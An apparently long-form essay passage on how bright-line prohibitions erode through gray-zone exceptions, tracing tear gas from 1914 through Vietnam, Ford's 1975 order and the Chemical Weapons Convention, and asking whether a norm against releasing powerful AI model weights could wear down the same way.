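# Threshold creep: how riot-control agents, incapacitants and low-yield nuclear weapons test bright lines, and whether a norm on releasing AI model weights could erode the same way

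## What bright lines are and how they might wear down

Threshold creep is the weakening of a clear rule through a series of steps, each small enough for people to accept. The idea comes up most often in arguments about weapons, a few kinds of which are subject to bright lines. A bright line is a rule simple enough that everyone can see at once whether somebody has crossed it, such as no poison gas in war or no use of nuclear weapons. Tear gas, incapacitants and low-yield nuclear weapons are gray-zone categories, which means people disagree about whether a prohibition covers them. Tear gas is a toxic chemical, yet police forces around the world fire it at crowds. Incapacitants are chemicals that sedate or disable people by acting on the central nervous system. Low-yield nuclear weapons are small by nuclear standards.

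Critics fear that accepting gray-zone weapons wears down the main rule. Defenders answer that the exceptions are harmless, or even that they help the rule survive. A similar argument has begun about artificial intelligence. An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A developer who releases open weights publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some people want a norm against publishing the weights of models above some level of danger. The worry is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could pass any such level without anyone objecting.

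### Why limits settle at all-or-none points

The best-known account of why bright lines matter comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980; first published in 1960). In one of its examples, two people must divide $100 without talking to each other, and they get nothing unless their claims are compatible. They can manage it because each will probably ask for half. Half stands out, whether or not it is fair, and each person expects the other to notice it too.

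Schelling thought that open bargaining works in much the same way. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can hold there, but one who retreats to 49 has no obvious place to stop, and the other side will expect further concessions. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can make a stand that its enemy will recognize, but the enemy would see no significance in a line half a mile behind the river.

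This problem is acute for enemies at war. Both may want to limit the fighting, but they can rarely negotiate the details, so each has to infer the other's intentions from its conduct. A limit that both can find this way has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. Schelling's example was gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use against one another. Both sides could recognize "no gas" as a limit without negotiating it. Other rules were possible, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been more sensible or even-handed, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind.

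Schelling proposed a test for nuclear weapons. Each member of a group separately writes out a limit on nuclear use, with any conditions they like about size, targets, warning or who may fire first. They win a prize only if all the answers match. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-none limits would find others who had chosen the same, while people who chose anything subtler would find few or none. He did not claim that this would prove which limits hold in a real war. His evidence was slight, mostly puzzles he had tried on small samples, and he said himself that the restraint in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than his theory.

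The theory suggests that it would be hard to accept small nuclear weapons while still ruling out larger ones, because yields vary continuously and no size stands out as the place to draw a line. A weapon's yield is its explosive force, measured in kilotons, and one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Definitions of "low-yield" differ, but many put the limit at around 20 kilotons, which makes the Hiroshima bomb a low-yield weapon. At the bottom of the range, as Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), designers could by about 1960 make nuclear weapons with less force than the largest conventional explosives. The more versatile the weapons become, the harder it is to find any stopping place other than not using them at all.

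He put this most vividly in a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, he asked, why not eleven, and if airfields are fair targets, why not bridges? He argued that a government that has accepted nuclear use in principle for one uniquely important target will find a second almost as compelling, and then a third.

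A line like this has authority because of what people expect of one another, so someone can weaken it deliberately by changing those expectations. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a government that wanted a free hand with nuclear weapons should erode the distinction between them and conventional weapons by using nuclear explosives early and often to move earth, especially in poor countries. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled how strongly arms controllers came to resist even harmless-looking steps of this kind. When engineers in the 1970s proposed generating electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, the experts he knew dismissed the idea without giving a reason.

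*Arms and Influence* acknowledges that a bright line may encourage restraint before it is crossed but weaken it afterwards. If everyone believes that the first nuclear explosion will lead to many more, governments will be more reluctant to cause one. But if one happens anyway, they will expect rapid escalation, and that expectation could help cause it. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, argued in 1962 that even a major nuclear war could and should have limits.

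### What makes a prohibition a taboo

Schelling's limits could hold between two parties acting purely on calculation, but researchers who study weapons taboos add that most of the people concerned are not calculating at all. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about behavior, a standard of right and wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm. People treat it as absolute, obey it largely without thinking and expect something awful to follow if anyone breaks it. Because she defines the taboo as a belief rather than a behavior, decades without nuclear use are not enough to show that it exists, nor would a single use be enough to show that it had gone.

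To argue that belief matters as well as fear of retaliation, Tannenwald points to wars in which there was no nuclear retaliation to fear. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Skeptics have material explanations for these cases as well, including a shortage of bombs at the start and worry about long-term consequences, and she concedes that the causes of something that did not happen are notoriously hard to establish. She claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though it need not be the largest. She also grants that the early norm was not yet a full taboo and became one over time.

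Tannenwald describes several effects of the nuclear taboo, two of which bear on gray zones. The taboo sorts weapons into "weapons of mass destruction" and "conventional" weapons. By drawing attention to the first category, it can also shield weapons in the second from scrutiny. American aircraft, for example, dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the combined force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. A strong prohibition may make the weapons just outside it seem less harmful than they are, which gives the owner of a gray-zone weapon good reason to want it classed as permitted.

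Richard Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, did the corresponding work on chemical weapons. In a radio interview, BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he traced the taboo to history more than to law. In his account, the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but not to pictures of civilians choking on gas, and each decade without gas made its use seem less thinkable. A tentative norm around 1900 had become a firm one by 2000. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* argues that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons. If Price is right, the taboo never followed the amount of suffering very closely, so showing that some gas is gentler than a bullet does not refute it. Critics of tear gas also cannot assume that the taboo covers it merely because it is a gas.

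### How the chemical weapons treaty draws its line

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, turned much of this taboo into law. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summary of Article I(1), its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. The scope of this ban depends on how "chemical weapon" is defined.

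The treaty's drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a shell. Article II(9) allows peaceful purposes such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, and, under II(9)(d), "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes."

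Article II(7) of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals outside the treaty's schedules (its lists of substances for inspection) that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. Article I(5), the product of hard bargaining, obliges each member "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare," so police may use tear gas but soldiers may not fire it at the enemy.

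Officials and scholars soon disagreed about how these clauses fit together. Stephen Ledogar, an American ambassador, told the Senate in 1994 that riot-control agents, though forbidden as a method of warfare, are not themselves chemical weapons. The lawyers Abram Chayes and R. Justin Smith and the biologist Matthew Meselson answered him in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argued that tear gas is a toxic chemical because it causes temporary incapacitation, and that the test of purpose, type and quantity therefore applies to it. On their reading, howitzer shells filled with tear gas are chemical weapons, since police have no use for howitzers, and their owner must declare and destroy them. Ledogar's reading would let an army build, test and store any number of these shells, provided it never fired them in war. The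 wording supports Chayes and his colleagues, since the definition of a toxic chemical makes no exception for mild ones.

By Schelling's standard, the CWC's line is fairly good, because war and policing differ in kind and states don't have to agree on how much gas is too much. The line is harder to apply where war and policing overlap. The treaty defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement," and governments still dispute how far the law-enforcement exemption reaches. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* warns that policing, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict can blur into one another. A soldier facing a hostile crowd in an occupied town, for example, may be doing all three.

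### Four ways a line could wear down

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) examines how one decision can make another more likely. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later series of posts on the article, he remarks that this can happen in many different ways, although the metaphor suggests a single process. A warning of creep requires only that one exception make the next more likely. As Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the next step need not be inevitable, or even probable. Volokh was writing about legislatures, voters and courts. The great powers are not subject to anything quite like a court, so his mechanisms need some adapting, but four processes seem to fit weapons.

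Relabeling an act can wear down a bright line without changing the rule. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* reports that American soldiers, politicians and diplomats were already arguing after the First World War that irritant gases belong in a different class from lethal ones. The label "non-lethal" has stuck. But relabeling can also fail, and the best evidence is the Eisenhower administration's attempt to treat nuclear weapons as conventional. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and a policy document that the president approved called nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions." The following year American officials told their NATO allies that these weapons had in effect become conventional, and in 1955 Eisenhower compared them to bullets. Yet by 1964 President Johnson was saying that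 there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and Schelling concluded that nobody can abolish a taboo by declaring it extinct.

A precedent forms when somebody does the disputed thing and others later cite it. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people assume an existing rule probably has a sound justification, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. The effect depends on what they perceive the justification to be. If the public believes tear gas is allowed because its effects wear off, it may accept a sedative as well. But if people think tear gas is allowed because police may use things that soldiers may not, the precedent doesn't help an army justify using chemicals. Officials sometimes try to set a precedent deliberately. In 1954, Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison besieged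 at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling cites, suggests that they also had in mind making such bombs acceptable for later occasions.

Building stocks and skills under an exception requires no change of belief. Volokh calls the general pattern a cost-lowering slope, and in *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* he advises decision-makers to consider how a proposal would change the cost of later ones. An army that trains with tear gas acquires launchers, manuals and officers who know how to fight in it. In 1996, Chayes, Meselson and Smith feared that toxic chemicals would enter military training and doctrine, and that a gradual return to a wider range of them might follow. They offered no case in which this had happened. Schelling's lecture suggests a parallel with nuclear weapons. He was confident that if Iraq had used gas to devastating effect on American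 troops in 1991 and the president had decided to escalate, the choice would have been battlefield nuclear weapons, because American forces had trained and equipped themselves to use them. Preparation can also hold a line. NATO and the Soviet Union both spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe, which Schelling regarded as an unspoken agreement to keep a war non-nuclear.

The last process is a moving baseline, where people judge each step against the one before it and lose sight of where they started. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents have forbidden him to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Small violations of a truce can grow in the same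 way. Nobody has to rename or cite anything, because each change is too slight to be worth a quarrel. The problem is especially relevant to AI, where developers often assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a stated baseline such as the models already available. Schelling adds that these tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union kept adding to its military presence in Cuba until the United States refused to accept any more in 1962.

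### The case for exceptions, and the damage from open violation

Gray-zone exceptions arguably protect the rules they seem to threaten. A prohibition that is too broad invites evasion or drives away governments that would have accepted a narrower one. Some states might never have joined a treaty that took tear gas from their police, and the police might have used guns instead. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* argues more generally that a society loses something real when it forgoes a good step because the people who favor it fear the next one. It counts constitutions among the tools for avoiding this loss, since people can accept a first step when something firm blocks the second. The CWC tries to do this by pairing the exemption in Article II(9)(d) with the ban in Article I(5), and the safety of the exemption depends on how firm that ban is.

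But a rule full of exceptions is hard to administer because each case has to be decided on its own facts. Volokh notes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that an intermediate position may collapse for this reason. Schelling's objection to "some gas" is the same.

Others worry about plain violation instead of creep, because they think it does far more harm. In 1960 Schelling agreed, at least about nuclear weapons. He expected the main inhibition to vanish with their first use in a limited war. By 2005 he was less certain. He thought the weapons might prove useful and lose their stigma, or their use might repeat the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the stigma.

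Syria offers some evidence for the second possibility. In August 2013 a poison gas attack near Damascus, the first on a large scale in 25 years, killed many civilians. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) argued that autumn that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied responsibility, governments and newspapers condemned the attack, and Syria joined the CWC. Price also observed that the gas had provoked a reaction that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. However, he was writing within months of the attack, and chemical attacks in Syria went on for years. The belief may well have grown stronger while the attacks continued, which is possible on Tannenwald's definition.

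A government that uses gas and denies it still publicly accepts that gas is forbidden, whereas one that uses a gray-zone chemical and maintains that the treaty allows it is proposing a different rule. If other governments don't challenge that claim, the rule may change without anyone having broken it. This is the strongest reason to take creep seriously, even if each step kills far fewer people than an open atrocity.

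### What to ask of each case

All of this is plausible, but none of it shows that creep happens. To find out whether it does, one can ask the same four questions about every episode.

Was there a gray-zone step, meaning an act that informed people placed on different sides of the line? Flagrant violations and acts that nobody minded do not qualify.

Testing the theory of threshold creep means checking whether each exception led to a further step. Many exceptions do not, and one that stays unchanged for fifty years counts against the theory. A history that included only the exceptions that spread would be worthless as evidence.

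The hard question is whether the first step caused the second. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a health commissioner in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that a measure to keep minors away from cigarette machines was not a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and other public accommodations. But opinion was turning against smoking everywhere, and the ban might have come without the earlier measure. Evidence that one step caused the next includes officials citing the earlier exception, or troops using equipment they acquired under it. A moving baseline leaves the least evidence, since its main sign is that nobody protested.

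We also need to ask whether a line was later repaired and, if so, how long that took. Governments can repair a line by renouncing a practice, closing a loophole or agreeing on a stricter reading of a treaty. Where they have done so, the earlier slippage was real but reversible. Schelling wondered whether the tradition of nuclear non-use could have recovered if it had been broken, but he did not know.

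## Tear gas from the First World War to Vietnam and the chemical weapons treaty

The usual example of threshold creep is the start of gas warfare in Europe. French and German troops fired irritants in 1914 and early 1915, and on April 22, 1915, German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. By 1918 the main armies were using lethal gas about as fast as their factories could make it. The irritants did come first, but it is harder to say whether they helped bring on the chlorine.

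### Irritants and chlorine, 1914 to 1915

Parties to the Hague Declaration of 1899 agreed not to use projectiles meant to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases." France soon looked for a way around this. As Arms Control Law recounts, a secret French military commission began work in November 1905 on gases that could drive defenders out of fortifications, under instructions to consider only those that were neither asphyxiating nor deleterious. It tested about 30 substances, rejected most of them as too aggressive and settled on an eye irritant. The Paris police adopted the same chemical in 1912, after heavily armed gangsters held off hundreds of officers in two sieges. By late August 1914 French soldiers were firing it at Germans, perhaps with weapons borrowed from the police.

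Historians disagree about whether France or Germany was the first to use irritants in the First World War. Julian Perry Robinson's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds little doubt that the French used them soon after the war began. The historian Simon Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts Germany first and dates the French instructions for using tear gas at the front to February 1915. French and German writers argued bitterly about this in the 1920s, because the answer seemed to settle which nation had started gas warfare.

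The early German attempts failed. On October 27, 1914, German guns fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle, and the troops under fire didn't notice anything unusual. On January 31, 1915, they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów in Poland, but the weather was too cold for the liquid to vaporize properly. The chlorine attack came less than three months later.

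Robinson judges in the SIPRI volume that once the German high command had grown used to using irritants on a large scale, it was "probably only a matter of time" before the command turned to lethal chemicals. But he also describes other pressures. The trenches had brought the armies to a standstill, Germany had almost exhausted its prewar stock of explosives, and the British blockade had cut off the nitrates needed to make more. The heads of the chemical industry were also urging the generals to try chemicals that would injure or kill.

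According to SIPRI, the Germans had already tested chlorine successfully by January 1915, and their attack with irritant shells at Bolimów took place on the last day of that month. Its failure confirmed doubts about gas shells that the high command already had. These dates do not quite fit the simpler account in 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, in which the irritant shells failed and the Germans then worked on new ways of delivering gas.

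The legal excuse that the French had found for tear gas also did not serve as a precedent for chlorine. Arms Control Law points out that the Hague Declaration had two separate loopholes. Irritants escaped it because their effects were supposedly harmless. Chlorine was harmful, but the Germans released it from cylinders, and the Declaration covered only projectiles.

Germany's early tear-gas shells influenced both the design of its later lethal shells and the way gunners fired them. The tear-gas shell fired at Bolimów became the basis for many later German gas shells, including lethal ones. When lethal shells reached German gunners in large numbers in 1916, the gunners followed orders written for irritants the year before, so they scattered the shells too thinly to do much harm.

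The irritants therefore probably made it easier for the generals to accept chlorine. But Germany had the world's leading chemical industry and a stalemate to break, so it might well have tried chlorine without the irritants.

In 1921, two American specialists, Amos Fries and Clarence West, predicted that tear gas would be used in the next war in quantities close to those of poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases." Blumenfeld and Meselson, in *The Military Value and Political Implications*, a chapter written around 1970, note that the prediction was wrong. The United States and Germany both stockpiled tear gas in the Second World War but did not use it in battle. In Korea, American officers sometimes asked for permission to use it and never got it. The great powers had gone from using every kind of gas to using none, so an exception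 does not have to be permanent.

### CS in Vietnam

That restraint ended in Vietnam. The United States began supplying tear-gas grenades to the South Vietnamese army in 1962. American troops first used CS, a newer tear gas developed in Britain, in December 1964, while trying to rescue American prisoners. The public found out in March 1965, after a reporter noticed gas canisters in a helicopter. His news agency reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were "experimenting with gas warfare."

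The story caused an uproar. On a visit to Washington, the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, criticized the use of gas. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records President Johnson's indignation. Time's *The Great Gas Flap* noted that the British had themselves used CS in Cyprus and British Guiana.

American officials said that the gas spared civilians. They cited a July 1964 attack in which guerrillas had driven villagers ahead of them and government troops had killed many women and children. In a press report from that March, *Gas ‘Saving Lives Of Civilians’*, a military spokesman said that the troops had used only police-type gases, and only when civilians were mixed in with guerrillas. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said on March 24 that he did not expect gas to be used in ordinary military operations, only for riot control or in similar situations.

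American forces used no CS for about five months while officials reconsidered the policy. In September, a Marine battalion commander used it without authorization to clear a tunnel in which he believed women and children were hiding with guerrillas. According to Blumenfeld and Meselson, some 400 people came out, including 17 armed guerrillas, and none of the civilians was injured. The National Liberation Front, the guerrillas' political organization, claimed that the gas had killed 35 people. An inquiry cleared the commander, and there was no outcry. Some people suspected that the incident was a deliberate test of public reaction, with a scapegoat ready in case the public objected, but SIPRI found that this suspicion rested more on inference than evidence.

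That autumn the White House authorized CS for use in Vietnam, and field commanders could treat it like any other weapon. In February 1966, eleven months after Rusk's assurance, the Defense Department announced that helicopters would drop gas over large areas to force enemy soldiers out of cover just before B-52 bombers struck. Troops also used CS to attack bunkers, escape from ambushes and protect landing helicopters. They used the largest share to make tunnels, camps and trails unusable.

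SIPRI compiled official figures for what the American armed forces bought. The CS figures for the last two years were planned purchases.

| Fiscal year | CS bought (tons) | Spending on riot-control weapons ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 170 | 2.9 |
| 1965 | 125 | 1.1 |
| 1966 | 761 | 16.8 |
| 1967 | 581 | 17.3 |
| 1968 | 2,409 | 66.3 |
| 1969 | 2,910 | 80.5 |

The total is nearly 7,000 tons. In *The Use of CS in Viet Nam* (1969), Matthew Meselson compared this with the roughly 12,000 tons of mustard gas that both sides used in the First World War. He acknowledged that the two chemicals act quite differently and made the comparison only to convey the scale. Meselson was a leading critic of chemical weapons, but the figures came from the army.

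Officials kept giving the humanitarian reason. In December 1969, Rear Admiral W. E. Lemos told a congressional committee that troops used CS to save "American lives, lives of our allies, civilian lives, and enemy lives." Under questioning he agreed that the guidelines, which recommended CS where civilians and fighters were mixed together, allowed its use in combat generally.

Such cases were rare. Soldiers interviewed in 1968 said that villagers almost always left before a battle, and that an empty-looking village was one of the surest signs of trouble. Blumenfeld and Meselson cite an American division that knew of just one occasion in its area when troops had used CS mainly because it was nonlethal. Enemy soldiers were advancing on a South Vietnamese compound behind a group of highland villagers. The defenders threw CS grenades, the villagers scattered, and the attackers fled because they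 had lost their cover. Uses like this, which Rusk had described, accounted for very little of the 7,000 tons.

Use of CS spread because soldiers found that it worked. They thought of new uses for it, the army developed munitions for those uses, and the new munitions made further uses possible. Blumenfeld and Meselson also think having so much CS on hand early may have made large-scale use harder to prevent. The army bought 367,000 pounds of it for Southeast Asia in fiscal 1964, almost two years before anyone had approved it for general combat.

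### The 1969 resolution and Ford's order

Many governments thought that the United States was violating the Geneva Protocol, or would have been if it had ratified it. On December 16, 1969, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969), declaring that the Protocol prohibits the use in war of all toxic chemicals. It passed with 80 votes in favor, 3 against (the United States, Australia and Portugal) and 36 abstentions. Many of the abstentions resulted from hard lobbying by American diplomats around the world.

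The resolution was not binding, and Britain soon took the opposite position. Its forces were using CS in Northern Ireland, and this domestic use affected how the government interpreted the Protocol's rule for war. It announced that the Protocol did not cover CS, though it still covered CN, an older tear gas. Blumenfeld and Meselson report that the cabinet was seriously divided and that most press comment was unfavorable.

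President Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, with a report from his secretary of state saying that it did not prohibit riot-control agents in war. It remained there for more than four years. The eventual compromise left the legal question open and changed American policy instead. On April 8, 1975, two days before the United States ratified the Protocol, Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, ruled out being the first to use riot-control agents in a war, apart from "defensive military modes to save lives." He also renounced the first use of herbicides, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases. The order gives four examples of permitted uses for riot-control agents:

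- controlling riots in areas under direct and distinct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war;
- reducing or avoiding civilian casualties when an enemy uses civilians to mask or screen an attack;
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas;
- protecting convoys in rear areas, away from immediate combat, against civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

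The White House (1975) text requires the armed forces to get the president's approval before any use of riot-control agents in war. This ended the freedom that field commanders had had since 1965. They clearly could no longer drop gas ahead of bombers or contaminate trails and tunnels to keep the enemy out. The permitted uses were close to what Rusk had described ten years earlier. However, the words "such as" before the four examples mean that the list is not complete. The renunciation was also a matter of national policy, so the United States did not concede that the Protocol required it.

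### How Article I(5) came about

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. When governments negotiated a treaty to ban the weapons themselves, they argued again over tear gas. Everyone agreed that police could keep it, but the United States also wanted its armed forces to be able to use it in some wartime situations. *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?*, an editorial written as the talks neared their end, described the choice as between a complete ban on toxic warfare and a partial ban that exempted the chemicals used by police.

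The negotiators compromised by putting riot-control agents in a separate paragraph. Article I(5) forbids members to use them as a method of warfare but does not call them chemical weapons. Governments that had objected to the use of tear gas in Vietnam got a ban on such use, while American officials could go on saying that tear gas was not a chemical weapon. A Conference on Disarmament paper from the final stage of the talks lists this obligation among the provisions that were agreed or nearly agreed. According to the paper, negotiators had found some of the solutions only in the previous few weeks.

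The law-enforcement exemption also changed during drafting. The draft quoted in the editorial allowed "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes," but the final treaty allows "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes." In the final wording, "domestic" applies only to riot control, which makes it easier to argue that the exemption also covers law enforcement by troops abroad.

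The negotiators probably left "method of warfare" undefined because they could not have agreed on a definition. They would have had to decide whether the phrase covers firing tear gas at enemy soldiers closing in on a downed pilot. Leaving it undefined allowed governments that disagreed about such a case to sign the same treaty.

Some scholars think the clause was not strictly necessary, since they already count tear gas among the treaty's toxic chemicals. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argue that the drafters almost certainly added it to prevent a repeat of the American argument over the Protocol. The Harvard Sussex Program (1994), a research program on chemical and biological weapons, discussed a similar reading, in which the clause adds emphasis because of this history and limits nothing. Both arguments draw on the treaty's wording,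 and neither is a negotiator's account of the negotiations.

Chayes and colleagues also proposed that "method of warfare" include any use of a chemical's toxic properties against enemy fighters, whether regular or irregular. Use against noncombatants would count only if it aimed to advance a specific military objective. Under this definition, guards could use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war, but a rescue party could not fire it at enemy soldiers, and troops could not use it on attackers hiding behind civilians. In 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the treaty, as other countries understood it, ruled out the last two uses when combatants were present.

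### The Senate's condition and the Iraq war

Several senators rejected that reading, and the administration gave way to win their votes. Shortly before the Senate voted, Clinton announced an agreement on riot-control agents (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). On April 24, 1997, the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions.

Condition 26 required the president to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot-control agents, even against combatants, in three kinds of operation: peacetime military operations in an area of conflict where the United States was not a party to the fighting, peacekeeping with the host country's consent, and peacekeeping in which the UN Security Council had authorized force. The certification, printed by the U.S. Congress, repeats the wording on combatants.

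The Senate also barred the president from taking any measure that would "alter or eliminate" Ford's 1975 order (Congressional Record, 1997). This preserves the order's exceptions as well as its limits. Clinton said he would carry out the Senate's conditions without prejudice to his constitutional powers, so a later president might contest the bar.

The dispute returned early in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a House committee in February that the rules on riot-control agents put American troops in an awkward position, since in many situations they could shoot people but not use tear gas on them. He wanted rules of engagement that allowed tear gas in some cases, such as when fighters were hiding among civilians. Britain, the main American ally in the invasion, said that its own forces would not use riot-control agents in military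 operations. Ten years after the treaty opened for signature, the two close allies understood it differently. Critics feared that using any gas in a war whose stated purpose was to rid Iraq of chemical weapons might give Iraqi commanders an excuse to use theirs. American troops seem not to have used tear gas in combat during the invasion.

### Does tear gas save lives in war?

Rumsfeld's complaint is hard to dismiss, because sometimes the alternative to gas is shooting people. Blumenfeld and Meselson describe a South Vietnamese general who banned villagers from carrying large loads of food, to cut off guerrilla supplies. American helicopter crews fired warning shots at people who were moving rice by bicycle. The riders began carrying women and children, knowing that the Americans would not shoot to kill. A gunner then dropped CS grenades in front of them, and they turned back. Under an absolute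 ban on gas, the crew would have had to either shoot or let the rice through.

Some lawyers would rather regulate how soldiers use weapons than ban particular kinds. *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents* (Kastan 2012) recommends that the United States consider new treaties on methods of warfare and stronger reviews of new weapons. Such treaties would distinguish using gas in a rescue from using it in a massacre more precisely than a ban on all gas can, but they would give up the simplicity that Schelling valued.

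Critics reply that troops who have tear gas can use it to help kill people. In 1965 an American captain in Vietnam told a reporter that gas would suppress enemy fire, letting his men get closer and kill more of the enemy, and that any women and children there would be no better off. In May 1967 an American division combined CS with air strikes and a ground assault on a dug-in force, and 74 enemy soldiers died. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant said that the gas had driven his men out of their positions and increased their losses. Blumenfeld and Meselson point out that gas could also force civilians out into the shelling, because many Vietnamese families had dug shelters in the floors of their houses.

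Tear gas may also kill people directly when they are trapped with it. Alje Vennema, a Canadian doctor at a provincial hospital, described 20 patients he had treated for gas exposure between 1965 and 1968. Nine died, including five children aged ten or younger. SIPRI could not verify that CS had killed anyone in Vietnam, but thought it would be arrogant to dismiss all such reports.

Another objection is that an enemy under fire cannot tell tear gas from something worse, and might retaliate with a more harmful weapon. This confusion may have occurred in Vietnam. In April 1965 Hanoi radio accused the United States of dropping lethal gases, including one it called "tiphosgen," which later National Liberation Front publications showed was a name for CS. The accusation may have been propaganda rather than a mistake. A German writer later claimed that the shells fired at Neuve-Chapelle in 1914 were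 retaliation for French irritant cartridges, though Germans had an obvious interest in blaming the French.

These objections apply more to some of Ford's exceptions than to others. Using tear gas on rioting prisoners in a camp carries little risk of either misuse, because no bombardment follows and no enemy commander has to guess what is in the cloud. The exception for civilians used as a screen is much riskier, because the gas would drift over enemy troops in the middle of a battle. Officials had also cited civilian screens to justify using gas in 1965, before CS came into ordinary combat use.

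### How far the creep went

Vietnam meets the test for a gray-zone step because governments sincerely disagreed about whether the Protocol covered tear gas. Within the war, the first exception clearly led to further ones. American officials approved CS for situations resembling riots, commanders found other uses for it, and the army bought more of it and designed weapons for those uses. The evidence that one step caused the next is much stronger for Vietnam than for 1915. Army manuals and journals described the spread at the time and attributed it to the troops' experience with the gas.

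North Vietnamese and guerrilla units also used CS from at least 1968, most of it probably captured or salvaged from American and South Vietnamese stocks.

But the creep did not reach lethal gas. SIPRI examined scattered allegations that either side had used nerve agents or other lethal chemicals and found all of them unsubstantiated. American policy on the more dangerous agents became stricter while the use of CS was near its height. In November 1969 Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemicals and extended the promise to incapacitants. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) notes that the promise did not cover riot-control agents and herbicides. Nixon could draw a line between tear gas and more dangerous agents even though most of the countries voting at the UN that December wanted tear gas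 prohibited too.

The war was not a severe test of that line, however. Blumenfeld and Meselson feared that once an enemy had good gas masks, tear gas would stop working and armies would want chemicals that attack the skin, such as mustard gas. Most guerrillas in Vietnam had only homemade masks, so American commanders never faced this pressure. SIPRI also doubted that lethal gas would often have been useful in the fighting.

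The same chapter makes a broader claim, that tear gas apparently came before lethal gas in every war in which armies had used lethal gas, including the First World War and the wars in Ethiopia and Yemen. Even if this is true, it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts only the wars that ended in lethal gas. It leaves out Vietnam, where about five years of American tear gas use had not led to lethal gas when the chapter was written. An army preparing for chemical warfare may also start with its mildest agent simply because that is the easiest to excuse.

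The use of CS may also have damaged the rule by making the United States reluctant to accuse others of breaking it. When Egypt used lethal gas in Yemen in the 1960s, the United States did not press for a strong stand at the UN. Blumenfeld and Meselson believe American use of gas in Vietnam was an important reason, though not the only one. If they are right, an exception can weaken a ban even if the country that made it never goes further.

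Much of the norm was later restored. Ford renounced most combat uses of tear gas ten years after Johnson's administration had authorized them. Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997, then explicitly banned what the Geneva Protocol had prohibited only on a disputed reading. But the United States kept Ford's exceptions, and the Senate added others for peacekeeping.

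## The gas used in the Moscow theater siege of 2002

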